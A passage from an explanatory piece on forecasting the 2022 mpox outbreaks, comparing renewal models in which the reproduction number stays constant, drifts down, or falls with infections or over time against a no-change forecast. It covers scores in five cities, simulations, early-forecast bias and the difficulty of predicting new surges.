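The decline is half complete at time T, and δ determines how quickly R falls. For example, if R0 = 3 and R_floor = 0.8, R is 1.9 at time T.

They made ten forecasts per outbreak, between the points when 5% and 95% of infections had occurred, and scored the predicted total for days 22 to 28 ahead. The score compares the whole range of predictions with the actual count. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error. On the logarithmic scale used below, a score of 0.3 corresponds to a single-number forecast that is wrong by a factor of about 1.35, and 1.1 to one wrong by a factor of about 3.

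| Model | Barcelona | London | Madrid | New York | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| R stays the same | 1.57 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| R drifts down | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| R falls with infections | 0.36 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| R falls over time | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The model with constant R did worse than the no-change model in every city. The model with an S-shaped decline did best in four cities and second best in Madrid. On the ordinary scale, where large errors in case numbers count most, it did best in all five, with scores 30% to 60% lower than the no-change model's.

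The model in which R falls with infections is the closest of the five to generalised growth, where the growth rate falls as cases accumulate. It beat the no-change forecast only in Barcelona, and only on the logarithmic scale. Green and colleagues attribute its poor performance to noisy early counts, which hide the link between infections and R and lead the model to underestimate how fast R will fall. Another possible reason is that men reduced their contacts and got vaccinated over time, which slowed transmission regardless of how many people had been infected.

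Models that assume transmission slows forecast better only when something slows the outbreak. Green and colleagues also simulated outbreaks in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. The model with constant R scored 0.13, while the one with an S-shaped decline scored 0.64, barely better than the 0.67 for a forecast of no change. In simulated networks with realistic sexual contacts, the constant-R model scored 0.67 and the S-shaped model scored 0.23.

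In the city tests, Green and colleagues also had information that a real-time forecaster would lack. They used completed case counts and needed the final total to place the forecast dates. All the renewal models initially assumed that R0 was probably around 10, with a plausible range of about 5 to 22. If that is too high for mpox, it may have worsened the constant-R model's forecasts most, because nothing in that model lowers R when early data are scarce.

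### Forecasts made while cases are rising

Models that assume growth will slow can predict the slowdown too early. In the simulations with realistic sexual contacts, both models in which R falls along a fixed curve predicted too few cases at the first three forecast dates and slightly too many later. Early counts contain little information about when the slowdown will begin, so the forecast depends heavily on the modellers' prior assumptions. The model with constant R predicted too many cases throughout, and the no-change model predicted too few early and too many late.

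The forecasts were less consistent for cities. The S-shaped model underestimated early cases in Madrid but overestimated them in New York, where other researchers had found that R rose slightly before it fell. The model with constant R and the one in which R falls with infections both predicted far too many cases before the peak.

A national forecast for the same disease was much too low. In their guide to *GrowthPredict*, Chowell and colleagues fitted the Richards model to the first ten weeks of US mpox cases, up to mid-July 2022, and estimated a final size of 8,300 to 11,000. *A MATLAB toolbox to fit and forecast growth trajectories* later fitted a generalised logistic curve to the series up to mid-December and obtained 28,000 to 31,000, about three times the early estimate. The two fits use different models, but the later one covered the whole outbreak and should be close to the reported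 total. Early growth in the Richards model is nearly exponential, so the error came from the estimated final size, not from assuming subexponential early growth.

New surges are harder still to forecast, because they occur only when the reproduction number, R, rises. Green and colleagues note that their models with a declining R will forecast too few cases if people cut their contacts early and later resume them. Suppose R has fallen from 1.5 to 1.1, and a model with a declining R projects an average of 1.0 over the next two generations. If people return to their old habits and R goes back to 1.5, new cases per generation grow by a factor of 2.25 instead of staying level, so the forecast is 56% too low. A forecaster who assumed constant exponential growth, with R held at 1.1, would do only slightly better, predicting growth by a factor of 1.21 and falling 46% too low, because neither forecast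 accounts for the change in behaviour. Green and colleagues recommend checking forecasts against independent evidence such as behavioural surveys, which might show a return to old habits before case counts do.
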